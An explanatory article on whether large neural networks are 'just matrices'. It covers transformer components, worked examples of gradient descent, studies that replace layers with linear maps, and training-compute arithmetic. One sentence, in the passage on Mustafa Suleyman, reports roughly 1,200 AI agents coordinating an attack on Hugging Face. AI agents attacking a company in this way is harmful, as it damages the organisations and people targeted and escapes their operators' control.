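# Are large neural networks "just matrices"? What gradient descent finds, and what that description explains

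## The claim, and the parts of a neural network it refers to

"Just matrices" (also "just matrix multiplication", "just linear algebra" or "just math") is an informal description of large neural networks, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A matrix is a grid of numbers used to turn one list of numbers into another by weighted sums, and a large language model holds billions of numbers in such grids. People who use the description usually draw a conclusion from it about what these systems can do, want or understand, or about how much is left to find out about them.

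### Who says it, and what they conclude

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a widely reported version of the claim in *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on 6 June 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*). He called AI "a computer program like any other". In a passage reproduced in AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023), he wrote that AI "is math – code – computers" and that people build, own and control it. He concluded that AI has no goals and will not come alive "any more than your toaster will" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). His main premise is biological rather than mathematical. He argued that evolution primed animals over billions of years for a struggle to survive, and that AI has no such history. A reader could accept everything he says about math and code and still ask whether training can produce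 goal-directed behaviour without that evolutionary history.

In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, published on 9 February 2026, Eryk Salvaggio answered a commentary in *Nature* which had declared that artificial general intelligence was already here. Salvaggio (2026) described a language model as "a dense set of numerical rules" for moving words towards plausible neighbours. He refused to call it intelligent because engineers build these systems to pass behavioural tests of intelligence, which makes it circular to judge them by the same tests. In *The Silliness of Thinking LLM AI Is Conscious*, the newsletter writer ephektikoi comes closest to the phrase "just matrices" in claiming that no arrangement of mathematics produces thinking, "however elaborate the matrices". This argument also relies heavily on a separate premise, that the English word "think"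 already implies a conscious subject.

Other people have started from similar descriptions and reached different conclusions. Adrian de Wynter, a researcher at Microsoft and the University of York, built a tiny working neural network out of goats in the strategy game Age of Empires II to argue that a language model is one of many ways to run a certain kind of math. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft researcher builds a working neural network out of goats*, he does not claim to know whether models have human-like traits inside. He objects that researchers assume such traits too readily, as 57 percent of the 315 papers he analysed did in their premises. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, also describes AI in deflating terms, though not mathematical ones. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), he calls AIs "sequence completion engines, internally hollow" and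 denies that they are conscious. Yet he also regards controlling them as an immense challenge, and cites the roughly 1,200 AI agents that coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Deflating accounts of AI have therefore accompanied both the view that it is as harmless as a toaster and the view that it is dangerous.

Some developers use the phrase to claim that they understand their own systems. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Anna Karenina, a Book Like Any Other* quotes the biologist Michael Levin on people who say of their AI systems, "I know what they do, it's just linear algebra". Levin replies that they do not even know what bubble sort (a textbook routine for putting a list in order) does, and that by the same reasoning the developers are "just chemistry". The newsletter calls the phrase a deepity, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for a statement with one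 reading that is true but trivial and another that is profound but wrong or meaningless.

### Three claims in one phrase

Two readings are not quite enough, because between the trivial one and the profound one lies a claim that people can test. The phrase runs together:

- The composition claim: the operations that a neural network carries out are matrix operations.
- The structure claim: training leaves simple linear-algebra structure in the matrices, for instance a few directions that do nearly all the work.
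- The explanation claim: nothing else about the network needs explaining.

Anyone with the program can check the composition claim by reading the code. Testing the structure claim requires measurements of trained networks or proofs about training. Whether the explanation claim holds depends partly on what one wants an explanation for.

The composition claim can hold where the structure claim fails. Before training, a language model's matrices contain random numbers. The model performs the same operations as it will after training, but it produces gibberish and has no learned structure. Training does not guarantee simple structure either. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, cite experiments in which networks memorised random labels for millions of examples. No rule connected the examples to their labels, so the weights could not have held a compact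 rule for producing the labels.

The structure claim can also be true when the explanation claim is false. A researcher might find that 50 of the 4,000 directions in a matrix account for nearly all of its effect, and still not know what those 50 directions respond to, or why the model gets one question right and the next one wrong. IBM's *What does AI look like?* (2026) raises a similar question after describing AI as enormous spreadsheets of numbers, which is why no other spreadsheet has ever been able to talk. Philosophers call the inference from "it only multiplies matrices" to "so it cannot understand" the redescription fallacy.

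### Matrices, layers and nonlinearities

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, and a matrix turns one vector into another. Each row of the matrix produces one number of the output, found by multiplying each entry in the row by the matching entry in the vector and adding the results. For example, if the matrix has the rows (1, −1) and (2, 1) and the vector is (3, 5), the top row gives 1×3 + (−1)×5 = −2 and the bottom row gives 2×3 + 1×5 = 11, so the output is (−2, 11).

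Maps of this kind are linear, which means that the output of a sum is the sum of the outputs. Any linear map between lists of numbers is a single matrix, so applying any number of matrices in succession does no more than a single matrix can. For example, if a second matrix with the single row (4, 0.5) acts on (−2, 11), the result is 4×(−2) + 0.5×11 = −2.5. The one-row matrix (5, −3.5) gives the same result directly from (3, 5), since 15 − 17.5 = −2.5, and it agrees with the two-step calculation on every other input.

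Neural networks avoid this collapse by putting a nonlinearity, a step that is not a linear map, between the matrices. The simplest common one, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others unchanged. In the example, ReLU turns (−2, 11) into (0, 11), and the second matrix then gives 5.5 instead of −2.5. With ReLU in between, no single matrix can replace the whole calculation for all inputs. Strictly speaking, "just matrices" is therefore false of every language model in use. The defensible version of the composition claim is that most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, with nonlinear steps in between that take little compute.

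The example is a small neural network with two layers. A layer is a matrix together with any nonlinearity that follows it. The six numbers in the two matrices are the network's weights. The numbers it computes from an input, here −2, 11, 0 and 5.5, are its activations, and they depend on the input. The network's architecture is its structure without the values of its weights, here a 2 by 2 matrix, then ReLU, then a 1 by 2 matrix.

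### Loss and one step of gradient descent

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. If the right answer for (3, 5) is 7.5 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is (5.5 − 7.5)² = 4.

Gradient descent computes, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight alone rose slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient. Each weight then moves in the direction that lowers the loss, by a small amount proportional to its rate. For the weight 0.5 in the second matrix, the rate is 2 × (5.5 − 7.5) × 11 = −44, so the loss falls steeply as the weight rises. With a step size of 0.002, the weight rises by 0.088, to 0.588. The chain rule of calculus extends the calculation back to the first matrix, where the weights in the bottom row have rates of −6 and −10 and move from 2 and 1 to 2.012 and 1.02. The other three weights do not change, because they affect the output only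 through the activation that ReLU had set to zero.

After this step, the network gives about 6.55 for (3, 5), and the loss is about 0.91. Training a language model means repeating the step many times, adjusting billions of weights and using new text each time. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the rates from a sample of the data, while Adam and Muon use more elaborate rules to turn the rates into steps.

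In this plain form, gradient descent has no term that rewards simplicity. Each step only lowers the error on the examples at hand. If trained matrices are simple anyway, the cause must be the data, the architecture, the starting weights or how gradient descent moves through the possible weights.

### Rank and singular values

Low rank is the kind of simplicity that matters most for the structure claim. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) maps any vector (x, y) to (x + 2y) times the vector (1, 2). Every output lies on one line, so the matrix has rank one. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has rank two, which is full rank for its size. It maps (1, 1) to (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its outputs include two independent directions.

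Singular values are the strengths of these independent directions. A standard procedure called singular value decomposition finds them for any matrix. They are 3 and 1 for the full-rank example, and 5 and 0 for the rank-one example. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

In practice, singular values are rarely exactly zero. Changing the last entry of the rank-one matrix from 4 to 4.01 raises its rank to two, but the singular values are about 5.008 and 0.002, and dropping the weaker direction hardly changes any output. Researchers who call a matrix low-rank usually mean that a matrix of low rank approximates it closely in this way. Such an approximation saves more storage as matrices get larger. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million entries, while a rank-ten approximation takes only 20,000 numbers. A large matrix of independent random numbers has many sizable singular values,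 so low rank after training would be a real finding.

But it would not describe what the network does. Swapping the rows of the rank-one matrix, so that they read (2, 4) and (1, 2), leaves the singular values at 5 and 0. If each matrix is used as a crude classifier that answers "cat" when its first output is larger and "dog" when its second is, the two matrices give opposite answers on every input except ties. Both have a very simple structure, but someone who knew only their ranks and singular values could not tell them apart.

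### Inside a transformer

Most language models use an architecture called the transformer. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4, for example, receives "metaphysics" as "met", "aph" and "ysics", as Millière and Buckner note. A model typically has about 50,000 different tokens, according to *The Simple Mathematics of Large Language Models* (Breeden, 2026).

The first step is the embedding, in which the model looks up a vector for each token in a learned table. Each vector typically has 1,000 to 10,000 numbers, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. At this point "bank" has the same vector whether the sentence is about money or a river. The model also gets the information it needs about the order of the tokens.

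Attention then brings in context by taking, for each position in the text, a weighted average of information from that position and the earlier ones. It uses three learned matrices, called query, key and value. The model multiplies the current position's vector by the query matrix and each available position's vector by the key matrix. It then scores each available position by taking the dot product of the two resulting vectors, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products. A nonlinear function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising e to each score and dividing each result by their total. Scores of 2 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The model multiplies each available position's vector by the value matrix to get the vectors it averages. If these are (10, 0) at the first position and (0, 10) at the second,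 the weighted average is about (8.8, 1.2). As a result, "bank" after "river" gets a different vector from "bank" after "deposited money at the".

Breeden gives two reasons for using three matrices. First, a dot product of the original vectors would be symmetric, but the relevance of "cat" to "sat" differs from the relevance of "sat" to "cat". Second, the features that make a word relevant may differ from the information it should pass on. For example, "cat" is relevant to "sat" because it is a noun in subject position, but the information it passes on is that the subject is a small domestic animal.

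Even without softmax, attention would not be a linear map of its input, because each score multiplies one activation by another. Doubling all the input vectors would quadruple the scores. A matrix multiplication inside a transformer is therefore not always linear in the input. Engineers also usually give the query and key matrices far fewer rows than columns, say 128 by 4,096. The scores depend on these matrices only through a 4,096 by 4,096 combination of the two, whose rank cannot exceed 128. This limit would hold with random weights too, so the combination's low rank is not evidence about training.

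A transformer runs several of these attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. A fourth matrix mixes their results, and the model adds the output to the vector it started from. The feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. It has the same structure as the small network above, with a matrix, a nonlinearity, and another matrix. The model adds this layer's output to the updated vector.

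Normalisation keeps the numbers in a manageable range. One common form divides a vector by its root mean square, which turns both (3, 4) and (6, 8) into about (0.85, 1.13), so this step is not linear either. Many current models normalise before the attention and feed-forward steps, while others normalise after them. Attention, feed-forward layer and normalisation together make up one block, and a large model has dozens of blocks in a row, each with its own weights.

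After the last block, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix with one row per token. This gives about 50,000 scores, which softmax turns into probabilities for the next token. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 1.39 for a probability of 0.25 and 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. Perplexity, a common measure of how badly a model predicts text, is e raised to the average loss, so average losses of 1.39 and 0.69 give perplexities of 4 and 2.

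| Part | What engineers fix before training | What gradient descent sets |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | The list of tokens, the length of the vectors | The vector for each token |
| Attention | Dot products, softmax, the number of heads, the matrix sizes | The query, key, value and mixing matrices |
| Feed-forward layer | The nonlinearity, the matrix sizes | The entries of both matrices |
| Normalisation | The formula and its place in the block | Scale factors |
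| Next-token probabilities | Softmax | The matrix that turns a vector into token scores |

Engineers also choose the loss, the training text and the step size. They first fill the matrices with random numbers, and at that stage the matrices "extract nothing meaningful", in Breeden's words. With vectors of 4,096 numbers and a feed-forward layer four times as wide in the middle, the matrices of a single standard block hold about 201 million weights, a third of them in attention. This count excludes the softmax outputs in attention, which the literature confusingly calls "attention weights". They are activations, which the model computes anew for every text.

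## How much of a network's work is matrix multiplication

Researchers test the claim that a network is mostly matrix multiplication by counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. In transformers, matrix multiplication usually accounts for over 99 percent of FLOPs. This count measures how much computation each part of the network takes, but not what that part contributes. To find out what the remaining operations do, researchers have removed them or replaced them with linear ones.

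### Operations and running time

*Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) counts the floating-point operations (FLOPs) in training one block of BERT-large, an early transformer for language. Matrix multiplication made up 99.80 percent of them, and softmax and normalisation made up 0.17 percent. The remaining 0.03 percent went to steps that handle each number separately, such as ReLU and adding a layer's output to its input.

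Matrix multiplication accounts for a high share of the arithmetic because the matrices are large, regardless of what the model has learned. In BERT-large, each vector has 1,024 numbers, and the middle of the feed-forward layer has 4,096. Computing one of those 4,096 numbers takes about 2,048 additions and multiplications, and multiplying it by the second matrix takes about 2,048 more. The nonlinearity is applied to it only once.

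Running time divides up very differently. On the Nvidia V100 processors that Ivanov and colleagues used, matrix multiplication took 61.0 percent of the time, softmax and normalisation 25.5 percent, and the remaining steps 13.5 percent. Normalisation does very little with each number it fetches from memory before writing it back, so the processor spends much of that time waiting for data, whereas matrix multiplication uses each number many times.

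Mickeler, Lion and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated electro-optic attention nonlinearities for transformers*, found a similar gap on newer hardware. For GPT-2 and a text of 8,192 tokens, they put matrix multiplication at 99.43 percent of the operations and softmax at 0.56 percent, but softmax took 22 percent of the running time on an Nvidia H100. They timed the steps of attention separately, which overstates the delay because engineers usually merge these steps to reduce memory access.

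Merging does not remove the problem, because softmax needs exponentials, which the chip computes slowly. In one clock cycle, each processing unit of an H100 can perform 4,096 matrix operations but only 16 exponentials. If the query, key and value vectors have 128 numbers each, computing and using one attention score takes about 512 matrix operations, or an eighth of a cycle. Computing the score's exponential takes a sixteenth of a cycle, so the exponentials need about half as much time as the matrix multiplications in attention. Mickeler and colleagues give the same figure. But these times depend on a chip built to multiply matrices quickly, so they are no better a guide to what softmax contributes than the FLOP count is.

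### A network that fails without its nonlinearity

A very small network shows how much can depend on a few operations that take little compute. It computes the absolute difference between two numbers, x and y. Its first matrix, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), turns them into x − y and y − x. Unless x and y are equal, one of these results is negative, and ReLU sets it to zero. The second matrix, (1, 1), adds what is left. For the input (7, 4), the steps give (3, −3), then (3, 0), then 3.

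The network performs nine additions and multiplications and applies ReLU twice, so matrix operations make up 82 percent of its work. Without ReLU, the two matrices are equivalent to their product, (0, 0), and the network outputs zero for every input.

If the inputs are bits, the absolute difference is the logical operation XOR ("exclusive or"), which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. A stack of matrices cannot compute XOR with any choice of weights. For any linear map, with or without an added constant, the outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum as the outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1). For XOR, the first sum is 0 and the second is 2. Theorists study stacks of matrices with no nonlinearity, called deep linear networks, as a model of how learning proceeds.

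For any one pair of numbers, a single matrix gives the absolute difference. That matrix is (1, −1) when the first number is larger and (−1, 1) when the second is, and no fixed matrix can switch between the two.

### Multiplying activations by activations

The FLOP counts above combine multiplications by learned matrices with those in which attention multiplies activations by other activations, which are not linear in the input. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Full Stack Optimization of Transformer Inference*, calculated how the balance shifts with the length of the text in BERT-Base, a smaller version of BERT:

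| Length of text | FLOPs: learned matrices times activations | FLOPs: activations times activations | FLOPs: all other steps | Memory traffic: all other steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 97% | 3% | 0.3% | 18% |
| 512 tokens | 90% | 10% | 0.4% | 37% |
| 4,096 tokens | 53% | 46% | 1% | 49% |

Doubling the length of the text doubles the work involving learned matrices but quadruples the number of attention scores, because BERT computes one for every pair of positions. At 4,096 tokens, nearly half of the arithmetic therefore consists of matrix multiplications that are not linear maps of the input.

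Engineers call transformers without softmax "linear transformers", although their attention is not a linear map of the input. *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) proves that when such a model handles a list of example pairs, each layer's output is a linear function of the input, but with coefficients that depend nonlinearly on the input. Because of this form, the models cannot represent some functions, such as a quadratic. But the coefficients change from layer to layer by nonlinear rules, and the paper finds that these rules can carry out powerful learning algorithms.

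### Attention without the rest of the transformer

Attention layers contain a nonlinearity, softmax, but a stack of them can still collapse, though in a different way from a stack of matrices. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) proved this for a transformer with only attention layers, without feed-forward layers or skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. As the number of layers grows, the vectors at all positions converge to the same vector. The matrix of activations, with one row per token, therefore approaches rank one, and the tokens become indistinguishable.

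This happens because attention replaces the vector at each position with a weighted average, which pulls the vectors together. As the vectors become more alike, so do the weights at different positions, and the next layer pulls the vectors together faster. If r measures how far the vectors are from being identical, the theorem shows that one layer reduces r to at most C × r³, where C depends on the size of the weights, the number of heads and the length of the query and key vectors. If C is 1 and r starts at 0.5, r is at most 0.125 after one layer, about 0.002 after two and less than a hundred-millionth after three.

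The theorem guarantees collapse only when the weights and the initial differences between tokens are small enough. In experiments, Dong and colleagues saw it well beyond that range. They also asked what protects real transformers:

- Skip connections matter most, because they give the original vectors a route past every layer. With them, infinitely many settings of the weights keep the tokens distinct at any depth. This proves that a transformer can avoid collapse, but not that training will find such weights. In three standard architectures, skip connections did play the main part in preventing collapse, both before and after training.
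- Feed-forward layers slow the collapse, since their nonlinearity can raise the rank again.
- Normalisation does not help. In this setting it amounts to multiplying the activations by another matrix and shifting them all by the same vector, which cannot make identical rows different.

The stack collapses even though every layer contains a nonlinearity, so nonlinearities do not always supply what matrix multiplication lacks. The most effective remedy is addition, a linear operation in the group that makes up 0.03 percent of the arithmetic in the count by Ivanov and colleagues. What a network can compute depends on how its operations are combined, which cannot be determined from their shares of the arithmetic.

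### Replacing one feed-forward layer with a matrix

A proof that some nonlinearity is necessary does not show how much of it a trained model uses. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) measured this by replacing feed-forward layers with matrices in six models of 162 million to 2.8 billion weights. Two were versions of GPT-2, and four came from Pythia, a family built for research.

For each layer he tested, Balogh ran 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through the model and recorded the inputs and outputs of the feed-forward part. He then computed the matrix, plus a constant vector, that best reproduced the outputs from the inputs. This changes the layer's output less than deleting its nonlinearity and multiplying its two trained matrices together would, because the fitted matrix can approximate the nonlinearity's average effect. Finally, he replaced the feed-forward part with the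 fitted matrix and vector, left everything else unchanged, and measured perplexity on other Wikipedia text.

| Model | Increase in perplexity, cheapest layer | Increase in perplexity, most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.38% | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 8.6% | 117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 3.1% | 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 7.4% | 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1.9% | 513.2% |

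Replacing the middle layers of both GPT-2 models raised perplexity very little. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing layer 0, the first layer, would raise it from about 18 to over 100. The row for GPT-2 Medium leaves out its first layer, whose replacement Balogh describes as catastrophic. He also writes that every model has middle layers whose replacement raises perplexity by less than 4 percent, but his results for Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B do not support this. He tested only five layers of Pythia-160M and six of Pythia-1B, so layers with smaller increases may exist.

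Even within one layer, the effect of the replacement varied widely between tokens. At layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, it raised the loss by 0.003 for the median token but by 0.45 or more for the worst 5 percent. Whether a token needs the nonlinearity also isn't a fixed property of the token. Balogh listed 221 tokens whose loss rose noticeably on average in one set of Wikipedia articles, then checked them in other articles. Of the 149 that appeared there, only 47 still had as large a rise, and 40 had a lower loss with the matrix than with the original layer. The list also failed to predict which tokens would be affected in fiction.

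Balogh concludes that context determines where a model needs the nonlinear layer, but his direct evidence for this is weaker than his evidence against fixed lists. He trained simple classifiers to predict that need and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the last layer, a classifier given only what context had added to the token's vector scored 0.605, while one given only the token itself scored 0.567. Another, listed as using the type of token, scored 0.607. None of them predicted the need for nonlinearity well.

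Replacing many layers with matrices raises perplexity far more than replacing one. When Balogh replaced 12 of GPT-2 Medium's 24 feed-forward layers at once, perplexity rose by 246 percent, and after some further training of the rest of the model it was still 72 percent higher than the original's. When he replaced only four middle layers and trained the model longer on Wikipedia text, its perplexity was 10.2 percent lower than that of the original, which had not had the extra training. Balogh writes that the nonlinear layers there were "actively harmful", but with equal training the unaltered model improved by 14.8 percent and the one with four matrices by 13.5 percent. Only a version that could blend each matrix with the original layer did better than the unaltered model, improving by 17.3 percent.

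The study is a single-author preprint, and its models are small and old by current standards. Balogh also left softmax and normalisation in place throughout, so even his most successful replacements kept most of the model's nonlinear steps.

### The linearity score of 0.99

A better-known paper appears to make a much stronger claim. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, reported a linearity score of 0.99 for the change from one block to the next in models that included GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM. To compute the score, they collected the vectors of many tokens before and after a block. They subtracted the average from each set and scaled each set to a total size of 1. With X for the scaled vectors before the block, Y for those after it and A for any matrix, the score is:

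score = 1 − (the smallest possible value of ‖XA − Y‖²)

The double bars stand for overall size, so the expression in brackets is the squared error left by the best possible matrix. A score of 1 would mean that one matrix exactly reproduces the block's effect on those tokens.

Skip connections can inflate this measure. A block adds its output to the vector it received, so when the output is small, the vectors before and after are nearly the same and the identity matrix already fits well. Suppose that a block's output is one tenth as long as the incoming vector, and that no matrix can predict any part of it. The squared error is then 0.01 out of a total of 1.01, which gives a score of 0.99. A block whose output has no linear component could therefore reach the published figure.

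Razzhigaev and colleagues themselves found that the contributions of individual blocks were small, and that linearity dropped considerably when they scored those contributions alone. They wrote that the linearity is "not as straightforward as it is initially estimated". *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) had already fitted matrices to the feed-forward contributions alone in BERT, using almost 900,000 word pieces. Depending on the layer, these matrices left 30 to 60 percent of the variance unexplained. A separate note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, argues against the word "linear" itself, on the grounds that the blocks make additive changes to a running vector and additivity is a weaker and less useful property than linearity.

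Other results in the 2024 paper also fit poorly with its title. Linearity scores that included the skip connections fell gradually during pretraining in every model the team had intermediate versions of. The researchers then trained small models with an added penalty that pushed the vectors of successive layers closer together. The blocks of these models became less linear, and a 650-million-weight model's average score on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, rose from 43.3 to 46.1. This shows that a model can become less linear and better at the same time, although the penalty may have helped for reasons other than nonlinearity.

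### Good fits with large effects

Later work has tested larger models and checked whether a matrix that closely fits a layer can replace it. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) measured fit by R², the share of the variance in a layer's output that the matrix reproduces. In a Llama model, the matrix for the first feed-forward layer had an R² of 0.96, but replacing the layer with it raised perplexity by 76 points. The matrix for the same layer of GPT-2 had a lower R², 0.79, but raised perplexity by only 2.6 points. Replacing the Llama layer with a fitted polynomial instead of a matrix raised perplexity by 43 points, although the polynomial's R² was only 0.002 higher, so a very small part of the variance accounted for a large part of the layer's effect on perplexity.

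*Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) found the same mismatch in a model with vectors of 768 numbers. Eight directions held 95 percent of the variance, but keeping only those eight raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441.

The same paper fitted matrices to entire blocks, including attention. In GPT-2 the R² was about 0.95 at every depth it reported. In Mistral 7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, it rose from 0.168 at the first block to 0.930 at the last. Replacing only the last block of Mistral with a matrix raised perplexity by 1.71 points, even though the matrix had 6.3 million numbers in place of 218 million weights. Replacing five blocks in sequence raised it by 151 points. Each replacement introduces small errors that the skip connections pass on. It also changes the vectors that later blocks receive, so a matrix fitted to the original vectors no longer fits the new ones well.

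Further training can hide part of the drop in performance, as it did in Balogh's study. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* replaced an early Llama layer, which made the model 16.2 points worse. After some retraining, the altered model was 5.6 points better than the original, but the same retraining made the unaltered model 16.0 points better.

Replacing a layer with a matrix may also do little harm because the model hardly needed the layer. *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (2025) compared replacing eight attention layers with fitted matrices against deleting those layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, with matrices fitted to Wikipedia text, perplexity on Wikipedia was 7.18, against 7.39 after deletion. With matrices fitted to C4, a collection of web pages, it was 9.57, against 7.48 after deletion. So when the matrices were fitted to one kind of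 text and tested on another, they did more harm than deleting the layers. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern.

*ReplaceMe* (2025) replaced each run of blocks it removed from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B with one fitted matrix. It likewise got better accuracy when the fitting text came from the same task as the test. A fitted matrix can reproduce much of what a layer does on one kind of text, but the original layer, with its nonlinearities, works across many kinds with the same weights.

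## The computation needed to produce trained weights

Training a large language model takes far more arithmetic than running it once. Developers usually estimate the total number of operations as 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text.

### Six operations per weight per token

The 6 is the number of FLOPs per weight per token. In the forward pass, from input to output, the computer multiplies the weight by an activation and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOPs. The backward pass takes about twice as many because it computes gradients for both the weights and the inputs of each layer, according to *CWM* (2025), a technical report on a language model for code.

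The small network from the first section shows both calculations. For the input (3, 5), its output was 2 too low, and the loss changed at a rate of −4 per unit of output. For the weight 0.5, the first product is −4 × 11 = −44, the rate for the weight itself. The second is −4 × 0.5 = −2, the rate for the activation 11. The computer needs this second number to get back to the first matrix, where multiplying it by the inputs 3 and 5 gives that matrix's rates of −6 and −10. In a large network, each product also needs an addition, because the computer sums a weight's rates over many tokens and an activation's rates over all the weights that use it. The backward pass therefore takes 4 FLOPs, and the total is:

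training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used this rule and gave the main term the rule omits, which counts the work of multiplying activations by activations in attention. According to *CWM*, that work adds 6 × S × d × L FLOPs per token, where S is the length of the text in tokens, d the length of the vectors and L the number of layers. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 126 layers and vectors of 16,384 numbers, this adds about 4 percent to the rule's total for texts of 8,192 tokens and about two thirds for texts of 131,072 tokens.

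*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* also left the embedding table out of N. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) warns that this biases estimates for small models. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six models by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, the embedding table and the final matrix that scores tokens make up 18 percent of the smallest model's weights but less than 1 percent of the largest's.

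The rule needs a different multiplier for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training favours the ones that score well. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate the answers, another to evaluate them with a reference model, and then an ordinary training step. These take 2, 2 and 6 FLOPs per weight for each generated token, or 10 in total. Published totals often leave this stage out. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small model, excludes it from its total and notes that the stages it counted for other models differ. A total for the final run also excludes the compute used by abandoned runs and preliminary experiments.

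### Checking the rule against Llama 3.1 405B

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports training a model with 405 billion weights on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, the same figure Meta reported. The match is so close that Meta probably used the same rule, so the match confirms the arithmetic but is not an independent measurement.

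The running time gives a rough check. Meta used up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 processors, each performing about 400 trillion useful FLOPs per second, roughly 41 percent of the chip's maximum. At that speed, the run would take 67 days without interruptions. Meta did not give the full duration, but it described 466 interruptions during one 54-day period of training, which is compatible with a run of that length.

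The number of gradient steps depends on the batch size, which is the number of tokens the computer processes before each change to the weights. Meta started with batches of 4 million tokens, doubled them to 8 million after training on 252 million tokens, and doubled them again to 16 million after 2.87 trillion. That works out to 63 steps at the first batch size, about 359,000 at the second and 796,000 at the third. The total of about 1.15 million is close to the 1.2 million steps in Meta's schedule for the step size.

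The 63 steps look odd because the same schedule used 8,000 steps for warm-up alone. If Meta meant 252 billion tokens, the first stage would have lasted 63,000 steps and the total would be about 1.19 million, which matches even better. Either way, training updated the 405 billion weights about a million times. Each update with the largest batches took about 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or about six seconds on all the processors.

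### Models that use only some of their weights

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Each block has many small feed-forward layers, called experts, instead of a single larger one, and a learned router picks a few of them for each token. The weights in the other experts are not used for that token. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, follows the usual convention of counting only the active weights as N.

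*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model of this kind, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on 33 trillion tokens. It has 1.6 trillion weights, with 49 billion active for each token. The rule gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, about a quarter of the total for Llama 3.1 405B. Counting all 1.6 trillion weights would give a figure 33 times too high. The largest batch held 94.4 million tokens, so training took at least 350,000 steps. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a smaller model, trained with batches of about 25 million tokens.

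| Model | Active weights | Training tokens | FLOPs by the rule | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | About 1.15 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | At least 350,000 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 12 billion | 25 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | About 990,000 |

These totals measure the computation used to search for good weights, not what the search found. The formula contains only the number of weights and the number of tokens, so training the same model on the same text with its words shuffled would take just as much computation, as would a run that failed to learn anything.

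Compute helps predict performance when developers keep the rest of the recipe fixed. Meta trained small models with at most 10²² FLOPs, combined their results with those of its older Llama 2 models, and forecast how Llama 3.1 405B would do on ARC Challenge, a test of science questions. The forecast was only slightly too low. Compute predicts performance less well across different designs. The K2 Team trained an ordinary model and a mixture of experts on the same 22 trillion tokens. The mixture used a seventh as many active weights, so its compute under the rule was about a seventh as large. Yet in the team's own tests, it matched the ordinary model or came within a few points of it on every benchmark.

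More compute also does not improve every ability equally. By the rule, DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about four times as much compute as the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Before the final stages of training, Pro scored 55.2 on a test of factual recall and Flash scored 30.1, but on a set of Chinese mathematics problems Pro scored 90.9 and Flash scored 93.6. A compute total does not show whether some other method would have found equally good weights with less compute.

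### Estimates for closed models

Outsiders can apply the rule only if they know how many weights a model has and how many tokens it was trained on, and the developers of the leading closed models generally do not publish these numbers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing trends, estimates training compute from other evidence. It has estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs and that training xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶. In mid-2026, Epoch AI listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, or 13 times the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. It also estimated that training compute for the leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

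When a developer has disclosed too little about a language model, Epoch AI infers the model's training compute from its benchmark scores, which are very indirect evidence. Such an estimate cannot serve as evidence that compute produced the scores.

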